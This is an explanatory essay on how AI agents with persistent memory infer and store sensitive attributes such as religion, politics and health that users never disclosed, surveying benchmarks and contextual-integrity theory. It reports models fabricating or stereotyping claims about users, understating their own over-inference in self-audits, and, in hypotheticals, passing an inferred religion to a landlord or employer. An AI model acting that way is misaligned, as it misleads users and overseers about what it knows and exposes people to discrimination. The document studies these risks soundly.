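# Preventing AI agents from inferring and retaining sensitive user attributes they were never told

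## What does it mean for an agent to know something it was never told?

An AI agent with persistent memory is a program, built on a large language model, that saves information about its user and consults it in later conversations. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have such a memory. Users don't have to repeat themselves, because an agent that has saved a project deadline can plan around it weeks later. But the agent can also use saved information to work out personal attributes the user never shared, which privacy researchers call attribute inference. It relies on cues, which are details that make some values of an attribute more likely without stating any of them.

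Most of the concern is about sensitive attributes, facts about a person that people widely treat as needing special protection, such as health, religion, political opinion and sexual orientation. Privacy laws, companies and researchers define the category's boundaries differently. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the announcement of a new memory system, lists health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity among the topics that Claude does not store by default. Criminal history and immigration status are on a stricter list of topics that no setting allows Claude to store. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of five commercial agents, uses 83 personal attributes, including blood type and union membership.

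Suppose a user called Sam asks an agent for a month of meals to eat before dawn. A few days later Sam asks for dinner recipes without alcohol, and the following week asks the agent to keep Friday middays free. Sam never mentions religion, and each request has many possible explanations. Together, though, they fit a Muslim who is keeping the Ramadan fast, which runs from dawn to sunset for a month, and who attends the Friday midday prayer. They also fit a nurse who doesn't drink, is working early shifts for a month, and sees a physiotherapist on Fridays. How strongly the requests support the conclusion that Sam is Muslim depends on how common such habits are among non-Muslims. An agent that treats Sam as Muslim may be making an over-inference, a claim that goes beyond what the evidence supports.

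Memory links the three requests, which would otherwise stay in unconnected conversations, and keeps them linked. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that persistence turns problems confined to a single episode into long-lived ones, because the harm is then in stored state and filtering the current prompt cannot repair it.

### From conversation to memory and back

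Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Leaving out the terms for goals and feedback, the loop comes down to two lines:

a = π(x, R(M, x))

M′ = U(M, x, a)

Here x is Sam's message, M is the current memory, R is the step that reads from M, π is the model, and a is the reply. U is the step that produces the updated memory M′. Because U takes a as an input, the agent's own words can end up in the record about Sam.

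The loop starts when Sam asks for pre-dawn meals and the agent writes a menu. A model then condenses the transcript into separate statements or a summary, and what it records depends heavily on its instructions. The extraction prompt in *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, forbids guessing. If a user asks whether a shoe is broken, the model must not record that the shoe is broken, and it must keep the assistant's own speculation out of memory. Under those instructions, Sam's entry should read something like "asked for a month of pre-dawn meals". The extraction prompt in *EvolveMem* (2026) instead instructs the model to produce at least 15 entries from each stretch of dialogue, put completeness above brevity, and include facts that the dialogue only implies. A model following that prompt could write "Sam is fasting for Ramadan".

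Strict instructions do not guarantee that an agent records only what it was told, either. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated users who talked with a support agent over 80 sessions, and instructed the model that summarized the sessions to record only what the user had said. The summaries still included cues, as well as values that the agent had introduced and the user had not corrected. For example, the agent might head Sam's menu "suhoor", the Arabic name for the meal before a day's fast. Sam likes the recipes and says thanks, and the summary notes that Sam is observing Ramadan, although Sam never said so.

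Du writes that in a well-designed system, the update step not only stores new information but also removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes merges several events into one general record. In Du's example, a user corrects the format of a date three times, and the memory then holds a single preference for day-month-year. Three requests to move a Friday meeting could become "keeps Friday middays free" in the same way.

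Weeks later, Sam asks for help with a team dinner, and the system has to decide which parts of memory to give the model. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models the usual arrangement as putting every stored statement into the prompt, followed by the new question. Other systems search the store and retrieve only what looks relevant. Either way, the prompt may now include Sam's pre-dawn meals, avoidance of alcohol and free Fridays together. The model might suggest a restaurant that serves no alcohol, which Sam would probably welcome. It might also suggest a halal restaurant, or ask whether the date clashes with Eid. Sam's answer then goes through the same process.

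### What the memory is made of

The simplest memory is a list of facts. ChatGPT's older "saved memories" work this way, and so do the topic files where Claude now stores memories. Sam could open the list, find the line about Fridays and delete it.

A running summary is looser than an explicit list of memories. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, contrasts the list with an improved memory that continually updates a broader summary of relevant context. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of the system behind that summary, describes a background process that draws on many conversations and picks up context without an explicit request to remember it. Drawing on many conversations at once is what matters most for attribute inference. ChatGPT already saved memories without being asked, and Jarin and colleagues cite earlier research in which users had not initiated 96% of the entries, but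 it wrote them during individual conversations. Background synthesis reads Sam's requests together, which makes the pattern visible.

Another Anthropic help page, *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, explains that Claude can search a user's earlier conversations and pull relevant passages into a new one. An agent that can search past chats doesn't need to summarize Sam's requests or extract anything from them in advance, because the original wording is still there.

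The last kind stores learned numbers instead of sentences. In *Latent Personal Memory*, Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026) compress a user's history into a matrix of these numbers, about 65,000 per user in one of their experiments. A small network turns the matrix into "soft prompts", vectors placed before the user's question that steer the model as words would. Das and colleagues describe the matrix's slots as interpretable, but none is a line of text that Sam could read and delete. Such numbers, usually called embeddings, can still carry personal attributes. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026), a study of recommender systems, cites earlier work showing that user embeddings leak private attributes, and that an attacker who knows the gender of only a small set of users can infer the gender of others from their ratings alone.

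Real products mix these forms, so information about Sam's Fridays may be in a saved entry, a summary and an old chat at the same time. Jarin and colleagues distinguish visible memory, which the user can inspect, from internal memory, which may stay hidden. In their audit, questioning the agents revealed more attributes than the visible memory covered.

### Extracted facts and inferences

"Asks for pre-dawn meals" and "is Muslim" are different kinds of statement, and most arguments about memory and privacy depend on distinguishing them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Park et al., 2026) describes two hops. The first extracts facts from what the user wrote, and the second derives higher-level attributes from those facts. In the paper's example, Alice asks for help with a short email requesting sick leave. She hasn't described her job, her relationship with her manager or her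 health, but a model with ordinary knowledge of workplaces can plausibly guess all three.

Monteiro and colleagues add that the mutual information between Alice's message and the inferred attribute is low, and that outside knowledge makes up the difference. This seems slightly wrong. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, given how the two vary together across a population, so it cannot be very low if the message supports a good guess. A reader without knowledge of the world lacks the link between the message and the attribute. Language models have learned many such links in training, including the one between pre-dawn meals and Ramadan.

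Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, describe a system that treats observations, such as screenshots, as factual records and uses them to generate propositions about the user, each with a confidence score. When a friend's wedding invitation appears on screen, the system gives a confidence of 1.0 to the proposition that the user has an invitation and 0.4 to the proposition that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. Eighteen people judged propositions the system had drawn from their own email, and rated them 76% accurate on average and 100% accurate where the system had given its highest confidence. If an agent's memory stores entries without such scores, an inferred "Sam is Muslim" can appear next to "Sam lives in Leeds" with nothing to mark it as a guess.

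The two hops are harder to separate than the terms suggest. "Asked for pre-dawn meals" reports an event, "eats before dawn" is already a small generalisation, and "is fasting this month" is a larger one that some people would still call a summary. In Du's date-format example, the system harmlessly generalises in the same way when it infers a preference from three corrections. A ban on storing anything inferred would therefore make memory much less useful. A narrower ban on storing inferred sensitive attributes is easier to defend, but somebody has to decide which generalisations about Sam are sensitive.

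### Four places where the attribute can exist

Sam's religion, or the agent's guess at it, can exist in four places, and "preventing" it means something different in each.

The agent's knowledge can be an explicit memory record that states the attribute, whether Sam said it or the agent inferred it. Prevention then means never writing the record, or deleting it. This is the easiest case to check, at least for anyone who can read the whole memory store.

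An agent's memory can contain cues that together imply a sensitive attribute without naming it. Sam's meals, recipes and Fridays are in the memory, but the word "Muslim" is not. Disclosing an attribute implied this way is called inferential leakage. To prevent it, the system would have to drop, blur or separate the cues, but Sam asked for help with those very things. Removing the label alone does little. *InferPriv* (2026), a test of such leakage in assistants, compared memory records that mostly named a sensitive attribute with versions that omitted the name but kept the same facts and context. When prompts asked the model to pay attention to privacy, the leakage rate for its replies was 21.0% with the original records and 20.6% without the name.

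During a conversation, the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, can also encode the attribute, even when the task does not require it. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the attribute from the activations. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) uses probes to measure how well a patient's recorded race can be recovered from a model's representation of a prompt. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted, but not whether the model uses it. Prevention would mean changing the model or its input so that the attribute cannot be recovered. The activations do not outlast the conversation unless somebody saves them, but if the cues are still in memory, the next conversation can produce the same pattern again. A rule about what may enter memory would not block this inference, because it is never written down.

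Finally, the attribute can show in what the agent does. It might suggest halal restaurants, offer a prayer timetable, or leave pork out of a menu when Sam only ruled out alcohol. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that recommends vegetarian restaurants to someone who never specified a diet. If the agent then chooses vegetarian catering for an unrelated event, an observer who hasn't seen its memory has good reason to think that it holds a vegetarian preference for its user. Preventing this means keeping the agent's choices from varying with the attribute, except where the user has asked for something that correlates with it. Sam did ask for recipes without alcohol, so some correlation is unavoidable.

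### Inference, retention, use and disclosure

People who want an agent to "not know" Sam's religion may want to prevent inference, retention, use, or disclosure. Preventing inference means the model never forms a conclusion about his religion. Preventing retention means the model may form the conclusion, but neither it nor the cues behind it are kept after the conversation ends. Preventing use means the conclusion doesn't affect what the agent recommends or does. Preventing disclosure means nobody learns the conclusion from the agent, including a colleague reading over Sam's shoulder or a caterer who receives an order from the agent.

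In practice, these can happen separately. An agent can retain the three cues for a year without drawing the inference, then pass them to a caterer who draws it at once. It can also infer Sam's religion every morning and keep no record of the inference. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" control reduces future references to a piece of information but does not delete its source, so it limits use and disclosure without changing retention. Monteiro and colleagues interviewed users who were divided along similar lines. Some wanted a misleading inference corrected or removed, while others were content for an accurate one to exist as long as other parties could not use it.

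Designers can intervene at three main points. A write-time rule determines whether information is stored in memory and in what form. A read-time rule determines which stored information the system retrieves and shows to the model for a given task. A response-side rule limits what the agent may state, presuppose or act on in its replies. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a gate at each of the first two points, one to validate what goes into memory and one to filter what comes out. Kaneko and colleagues tested a response-side rule, a short instruction not to state or presuppose personal attributes.

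Claude already applies a write-time rule to sensitive topics by default, but Sam's case shows where the rule becomes hard to apply. It should keep "Sam is Muslim" out of memory. As Anthropic describes it, however, the rule goes by topic, and an entry saying that Sam keeps Friday midday free appears to be about scheduling. Storing that entry gives the model a cue to Sam's religion in every later conversation, but without it the agent will book Sam a meeting at noon on Friday.

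## How well can language models infer health, religion or politics from indirect cues?

Language models can usually tell which country a person lives in, and often the person's gender, from conversations that state neither. There is less evidence on religion and politics. There is even less on health, because researchers have mostly tested attributes that are easier to check. Models also make many claims about users that have no basis in what the users said.

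### From Facebook likes to Reddit comments

Predicting religion and politics from indirect cues predates today's language models. In *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013), Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel trained simple statistical models on the Facebook "likes" of more than 58,000 American volunteers. Given one person from each group, the models could identify which was the Democrat and which the Republican 85% of the time, and which was the Christian and which the Muslim 82% of the time. But the method needed a separate model for each attribute, trained on a large group of people who had already disclosed it.

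A language model can infer personal attributes from indirect cues because it learned links between the two in training. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested whether nine off-the-shelf models could infer such attributes from a person's online comments. In one example, someone complains about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting to make a hook turn. GPT-4 infers that the writer is from Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

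Staab and colleagues' main dataset held 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016. The researchers read the profiles and labelled eight attributes wherever they could: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels that the researchers were at least "quite certain" of, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2%. Unlike the models, the researchers could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from. The labelling took them about 112 hours. They estimated that the models were 240 times faster, at a hundredth of the cost.

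GPT-4's 85.5% score covers only attributes that a human reader had found in the text. With 520 people and eight attributes, 4,160 labels were possible, and the score is based on 1,066 of them. It shows that GPT-4 could find most of what a patient human could find, but not that it has an 85% chance of guessing a random user's income. The labels were also the researchers' own conclusions, not answers from the Reddit users.

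Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser from Microsoft, which masked every place, age, date, organisation and similar detail it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, even though the tool was supposed to have removed the locations. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the labels that humans had found easiest, often because the person had stated the attribute, but by only 14 points on labels of medium difficulty. This kind of masking leaves in dialect words and local habits, which newer tools try to rewrite.

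None of the eight attributes Staab and colleagues tested was health, religion or politics. They mention mental health only as something an attacker might infer.

### Scoring a guess

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, define the task formally. Texts go in, attribute values come out, and the score is the number of matches. For a single attribute and N users, their definition comes down to two lines:

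ŷ = M(P(t))

accuracy = (1/N) × the number of users for whom ŷ = y

Here t is everything a user has written, P puts that text into a prompt asking for the attribute, M is the model, ŷ is the model's guess, and y is the true value. Yan and colleagues count the correct guesses across several attributes and assume an attacker who wants to maximize that count.

No attacker has to set this up when an agent has persistent memory. The prompt for Sam's team dinner already contains much of what P(t) would contain, but it ends with a different question.

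Accuracy can be a misleading score. If 60 of an agent's 1,000 users are Muslim, a program that always answers "not Muslim" is 94% accurate without inferring anything. Suppose a language model instead labels 80 users as Muslim and is right about 45 of them. It is also right about 905 of the 920 users it labels "not Muslim", so its accuracy is 95%. That is only one point higher, even though the model has identified three-quarters of the Muslim users and wrongly labeled 35 others as Muslim.

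Many researchers therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of people labeled as members of a group who really belong to it, here 45 out of 80. Recall is the share of the group that the model finds, here 45 out of 60. These give an F1 of 0.64. A common variant, weighted F1, averages the F1 scores for every group in proportion to group size, so large groups dominate it again. In this example the language model's weighted F1 is 0.95, and the program that always answers "not Muslim" gets 0.91. A weighted F1 is therefore hard to interpret without the score for always guessing the most common value.

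### Evidence from chat histories

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The volunteers also gave their age, gender and country, so the researchers could check guesses against people's own answers. The researchers removed every message that a filter had flagged as stating the user's demographics, such as "I am a single mom of two". They then asked Llama 3.3 70B, a freely downloadable model from 2024, to guess the users' demographics from the remaining messages.

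| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest value | Classifier trained on word and style statistics | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The scores are weighted F1. Llama clearly succeeded at inferring country. Its advantage on gender looks smaller in plain accuracy, because it classified 76% of the volunteers correctly and calling everyone a man would have been correct for 66%. On age, it barely beat a much simpler classifier. When Llama settled on the right country or gender, it usually did so within the first 5% of a person's history, so an agent would not need months of memory to make these guesses.

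Llama's mistakes followed a pattern. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, but only 56 of the 697 men for women. It placed none of the 59 volunteers over 45 in the right age bracket. When it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or Britain in 113 of 124 cases. In a sample of Llama's explanations for its guesses, Zaman and Garimella found that it associated technical topics with being male, technical skill with being Western, fluent English with being American, and current interests with being young. These associations are right often enough to raise the average score, but they repeatedly fail for the same kinds of people.

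*StreamProfileBench* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests models in a setting closer to how an agent's memory works. A model receives a batch of someone's social media posts and the profile it wrote after the previous batch, then updates the profile. It must also pick, from a pool of topic tags, the ones that this person will use next. A quarter of the tags in each pool are correct. Wang and colleagues ran 14 models on data from more than 7,000 users of five Chinese platforms. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, found 52.3% of the correct tags. Random guessing found 23.7%, and matching the posts to tags with similar meanings found 33.6%, about as many as several of the language models did.

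The models were much better at recognising interests that continued than at spotting new ones, and they kept picking interests that the person had dropped. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly chose 48% of the abandoned tags it was offered, and most of the other models chose more. Two of the three models that Wang and colleagues examined further did better when they updated a profile batch by batch than when they read all the posts at once. If that holds for assistants, an agent that keeps a running summary could draw better inferences than one that rereads old chats. But *StreamProfileBench* scores only interests, so it doesn't test whether a model can infer someone's religion from a cue such as an interest in fasting recipes.

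Researchers also often try to infer personality. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to sort each person into one of three levels on a trait. The model beat chance "in multiple cases". They highlight extraversion, for which accuracy on conversations about relationships and personal reflection was 44% above the baseline. This is a relative gain, so if the baseline were one in three, the accuracy would be 48%.

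Desmarais (2026) reports a top accuracy of 61% but gives no baseline in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, a news report on the same research. Desmarais also reports that the predictions improved with longer chat histories and were weakest for conscientiousness.

Earlier results on personality are mixed. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) reports an average correlation of 0.44 between GPT-4's estimates and people's actual scores, but only when the chatbot was instructed to draw out relevant information. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), which used 555 interviews, found that models that year were still quite limited at this task. An agent that chooses its own questions may therefore learn more than one that only reads what the user writes.

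### Religion, politics and health

Zaman and Garimella had fuller information for 212 of their Indian volunteers, including their religion and how they had voted in the 2024 general election. Llama used the volunteers' ChatGPT histories to classify their religion as Hindu, Muslim, Christian or other, and their vote as for the ruling party, the main opposition or another party. Its weighted F1 score was 0.71 for religion and 0.52 for voting.

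The paper gives no baseline for either score, but one can be estimated. Always guessing the most common value gives a weighted F1 of 2p²/(1 + p), where p is the share of the group with that value. This formula reproduces the baselines that Zaman and Garimella report for gender and country. About 80% of India's population is Hindu. If that was also true of the 212 volunteers, always answering "Hindu" would have scored 0.71, the same as Llama.

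People who donate their chat histories may not resemble the country as a whole, so Llama may still have learned something about their religion, but its score of 0.71 doesn't show that it did. Its lower score for voting, 0.52, is better evidence that it learned something from the chats. A program that always guessed the same party would reach 0.52 only if about two-thirds of the volunteers had voted the same way, which is possible but would make them a lopsided group.

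The same people's YouTube searches gave a higher score for religion, 0.83. Guessing the same religion for everyone would match that score only if about 88% of the volunteers shared it. But some of the searches were fairly direct cues, such as "namaz ka tarika", which asks how to perform the Muslim prayer, and the name of a Hindu devotional hymn. Llama also used weaker cues, such as whether someone searched in Urdu or Hindi script and whether they watched Pakistani or Indian dramas. Sam's three requests are closer to these weaker cues, for which the study gives no separate score.

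The work on health is mostly about what people say outright. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from the same four countries and found personal health data, broadly defined to include diet, exercise and sleep habits, in 21.31% of them. They also report that ChatGPT's memory recorded passing symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits. This kind of health inference would turn a question about a bad week's sleep into a record of insomnia. But they had no medical records to compare with the memories, so they could not measure how many of the diagnoses were right.

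None of these studies measures how accurately a model infers a health condition that the user never mentioned. The language-model evidence on religion and politics comes from 212 people in one country and a model from 2024, so it is weaker in some ways than the 2013 Facebook study. Ethical concerns may partly explain why the evidence is limited. Zaman and Garimella also asked the Indian volunteers about caste, but left it out of the experiment because they feared that predicting it would help to legitimise caste profiling.

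Models that can infer Melbourne from a mention of a hook turn can probably also infer Ramadan from a mention of pre-dawn meals. Companies now use considerably stronger models than Llama 3.3 in their agents. These experiments do not establish how often such inferences would be right.

### Claims without support

Accuracy tests force a model to answer a question about the user. An agent that is writing a menu or a letter can volunteer claims that nobody asked for. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, built a benchmark called MirageBench to count those that go beyond the evidence. They wrote or collected 150 fictional personas, each with a full profile of 15 attributes, and gave the model just three facts about each one. A typical persona works as a software engineer in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee. The model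 then had to do six things for this person:

- write a dating profile
- plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city
- write a letter of recommendation
- choose a birthday present
- describe the person's home
- say what stresses the person most

A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked out every claim about the user and sorted it into one of four categories. "Enjoys rock climbing" is grounded, because the user said so. It is reasonable to guess that someone who was watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl. "Has a modern, functional apartment" is a stereotype if the only basis for it is that the person writes software. "Wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure" is a fabrication, because the user never mentioned wanting to meet people. Stereotypes and fabrications both count as over-inference. A person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the model's labels, and the two agreed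 95% of the time on whether a claim was an over-inference.

Across 12 models and 143,616 claims, the share of claims that were over-inferences ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B, the smallest model whose size is public. On average, 31% of claims were fabrications and 10.5% were stereotypes about a group.

The rates depend heavily on the task, however. Over-inference ran from 27% for the birthday present to 58% for the description of the home. Somebody who asks an assistant to imagine their apartment presumably knows the answer will be made up, and the models had instructions to be "specific and personalized". Sun and colleagues write that users never communicated nearly half of what a personalised model "knows" about them. That seems too strong, because the benchmark measures what models write when a task invites invention. An agent that only has to record Sam's lunch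 hours should over-infer much less. The letters of recommendation are more worrying, because 48% of their claims were over-inferences and a third party would read them as fact.

MirageBench also splits its personas into three groups of 50. Stereotypical personas fit common expectations about their job or background, counter-stereotypical ones defy them, and neutral ones do neither. One counter-stereotypical persona is a male kindergarten teacher who knits and has just lifted 500 pounds. Models over-inferred in 44.8% of their claims about stereotypical personas and 37.0% of their claims about counter-stereotypical ones, and the rate was higher for stereotypical personas in all 12 models. This may be because an unusual combination of facts gives the model fewer ready-made associations to draw on.

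This doesn't mean that models understand unusual people better, because the judge decided whether each claim followed from the three facts, not whether it was true of the persona. A guess based on a stereotype counts as over-inference whether or not it is true, but it is more likely to be false about someone who defies the stereotype. Zaman and Garimella, who did measure errors, found that women and older people with technical interests were among those Llama misread.

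### Asking the model to check itself

Having a model review its own claims may be a poor safeguard against storing over-inferences in memory. Sun and colleagues asked each of 12 models to sort the claims in its own responses into the same four categories. Qwen3-8B classified 13% of its claims as over-inferences, while the judge classified 49% that way. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 58% and 43%. Models that classified fewer of their own claims as over-inferences tended to have more of them by the judge's count, with a rank correlation of −0.60.

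That correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 12 models, some of them from the same company. Its 95% interval includes zero (−0.90 to +0.06), and Sun and colleagues call the finding exploratory. Even so, a company that picked the model with the lowest self-reported rate would have picked the worst one in this test. The most likely explanation is that some models apply the word "reasonable" more broadly than others.

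Comparing responses from a single model gave better results. Sun and colleagues tested whether a model's own figure for over-inference could separate the responses in which it over-inferred most from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.58 and 0.83, most of them above 0.75. The researchers conclude that a self-audit can help a model filter its own claims. But the test compared whole responses, because the model and the judge had not extracted the same claims from each response. A model might correctly rate its description of Sam's home as mostly invented, yet be unable to identify which sentence to leave out of memory.

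The models did much better when Sun and colleagues gave them the three facts and asked what they could infer. The judge then rejected only 0.7% to 4.6% of their inferences. So models can distinguish evidence from guesswork, at least when the task calls for it, but they mostly fail to do so while writing something else.

In a smaller experiment, Sun and colleagues had each model update a structured memory of the user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 removed almost nothing from its list of inferred attributes, which grew from an average of 18.5 after the first round to 125 after the last. For example, it kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Two other models replaced most of their memory each round.

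This experiment used only two personas, and the instructions told the models not to delete an entry unless a new message directly contradicted it. The instructions therefore explain part of the growth. They are a less likely explanation for the failure to remove the "urban professional" entry, because they allowed the models to delete contradicted entries. Wrong values can also become entrenched in the conversation itself.

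Like the other benchmarks, MirageBench does not measure how often an agent makes up sensitive attributes, such as a user's religion. Its template for new personas covers age, diet, relationship status, pets and taste in media, but not health, religion or politics.

### The harm in a wrong guess

Wrong inferences are a privacy problem as well as a quality problem, because people who act on a label usually don't check it. Suppose Sam is a nurse who works early shifts, and an agent helping Sam find a flat wrongly infers that Sam is Muslim and mentions it in a message to the landlord. A landlord who doesn't want Muslim tenants will turn Sam away just as if it were true. Sam may never learn why, and is unlikely to think of correcting a claim about religion when the subject never came up.

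Zaman and Garimella argue that the two harms fall on different people. Users who match a model's associations lose privacy because its guesses about them are right, while those who don't match are misdescribed. In this data, the misdescribed users were disproportionately women, older people and Pakistanis. If companies used such guesses to decide who sees an advertisement for a job or a loan, these users could miss opportunities because the guesses about them were wrong.

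Wrong guesses are sometimes less harmful than right ones. If an agent mistakenly decides that Sam likes jazz, Sam gets a poor recommendation. A false label can even protect someone who wants to hide the true one. When a model won't refuse to guess, one of Yan and colleagues' methods adds text to a person's post that pushes the model towards a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman, and they count that as a successful defence. This protects someone on a public forum who wants to keep strangers from learning the truth, but a personal agent will go on to plan meals, book restaurants and write messages for its user based on the wrong answer.

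For the same reason, more accurate models would not solve the problem. A better model would be less likely to mistake Sam the nurse for a Muslim, but more likely to identify a Muslim user who had chosen not to mention religion.

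## When does an inference about a person violate their privacy?

Researchers who study privacy in AI systems often start from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. *Trojan Horse*, a critique of the theory, describes it as perhaps the dominant account of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. Nissenbaum introduced it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. She argued that each social setting has norms about personal information, and that collecting or passing on information against those norms violates privacy. Surveillance can therefore violate people's privacy on a public street, even though little of what they do there is secret.

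A norm of this kind has five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition on which the information passes from sender to recipient. When a patient describes a symptom to a doctor, the patient is both subject and sender, the doctor is the recipient, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the information is the same, but the recipient is new and the doctor has broken confidentiality. Consent is only one of many transmission principles. Others listed in *Privacy in Context* (Nissenbaum, 2010) include need, reciprocity, compulsion and sale.

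The 2004 paper had separate norms for what information is appropriate in a setting and for how it may be distributed. Nissenbaum later merged them. A short 2007 essay, also called *Privacy in Context*, explains that she did so because attempts to formalise the theory had shown that the type of information works like any other parameter.

Breaking an established norm creates only a presumption that something is wrong. The next step is to ask who gains and who loses, how the new flow of information affects values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. For example, Nissenbaum accepts that doctors must break confidentiality to report certain diseases to public health officials, because this supports the aims of healthcare.

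### The meal plan and the work trip

Sam's request for a month of pre-dawn meals easily fits these norms. Suppose Sam later asks the same agent to book a work trip through their employer's travel desk.

| Parameter | Meal plan | Work trip |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sam, as someone cooking at home | Sam, as an employee |
| Sender | Sam | The agent, on Sam's behalf |
| Recipient | The agent and the company that runs it | The travel desk, the airline and the hotel |
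| Information type | Mealtimes and ingredients | Dates, times and travel requirements |
| Transmission principle | Sam volunteers it to get a menu | The agent passes on what the booking needs |

If the agent avoids flights at midday on Friday, it passes on a fact about Sam's schedule that is needed for the booking. If it also orders what airlines call a "Muslim meal", the travel desk learns something about Sam's religion from the itinerary. This would be fine if Sam had asked for the meal, but nobody did, and Sam gave the agent the cues to get a menu, not to inform an employer. Several benchmarks now test whether agents respect such norms when they pass information on.

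### A fact that nobody sent

The work trip is a fairly easy case because information visibly reaches somebody new. The agent's own guess is harder to assess. Sam had a good reason to tell the agent about the meals, the alcohol and the Fridays, and each of these flows was appropriate. But the agent may now have concluded that Sam is Muslim, which Sam never told it.

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) illustrates this problem with a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party mentions that the first person to confess to him admitted to a murder. Another guest greets the priest and says he was the first to confess to him. Neither man has called the guest a murderer, but anyone who heard both remarks can infer that he is one.

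Nissenbaum argues that legitimately obtaining "lower-order" data does not entitle a company to freely use the "higher-order" data derived from it, although companies tend to assume that it does. For example, an insurer that has acquired step counts and body weights from a fitness company could use them to predict heart disease. In Nissenbaum's view, the insurer should not treat that prediction like a step count, because people expect medical confidentiality to cover heart disease, and being able to derive it from step counts does not remove that expectation.

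The norms for an inferred conclusion don't automatically apply to every cue behind it. Retailers can infer pregnancy from purchases of toiletries and vitamins, but that alone doesn't make a vitamin receipt a medical record. Still, tighter rules on the cues are sometimes reasonable. Nissenbaum compares them to ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which is harmless on a field but can go into a bomb. In 2011 the US government proposed requiring large buyers of it to register.

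This leaves open whether the agent wrongs Sam and, if so, whether it does so by drawing the inference, by retaining it, or only by using or disclosing it.

Nissenbaum comes close to treating the inference itself as a new flow of information. If norms allow Facebook to learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, she argues, then learning it through analytics is still a presumptive violation. By that standard, the agent would wrong Sam as soon as it concluded that Sam is Muslim, even if it discarded the conclusion a second later. The standard covers people who object to others knowing such things about them as well as to others revealing them. But it also makes a lot of ordinary human behaviour wrong. A colleague who notices that Sam isn't eating lunch this month may well draw the same conclusion, and most people would ask the colleague to be tactful about it rather than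 to avoid drawing it.

It is also unclear who the parties to such a flow would be. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) classifies attribute inference as an incident in which a malicious user learns something about a bystander. Here Sam is the user, and perhaps no other person learns anything.

Treating retention as a flow is more promising. Nissenbaum defines a flow as a passage from one party to another, which strictly excludes a note that an agent saves for itself. But her norms identify parties by their roles, and an agent that helps with cooking in March and business travel in June has two roles. Its memory carries information from one to the other. Nissenbaum also holds that one party recording the contents of a shopping cart is not equivalent to ten people each glancing into it. Treating retention as a flow covers the cues as well as the conclusion,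 because both end up in the later setting.

Judging whether information may pass from one context to another works less well when an agent's memory is made of learned numbers. Nissenbaum calls mouse clicks, GPS coordinates and raw sensor readings "data primitives", and argues that privacy norms can't attach to them until somebody interprets them, because people have no expectations about data that means nothing to them. A matrix that encodes a user's history has the same problem, since no one could say whether a given slot in it may appropriately pass from a cooking context to a travel one.

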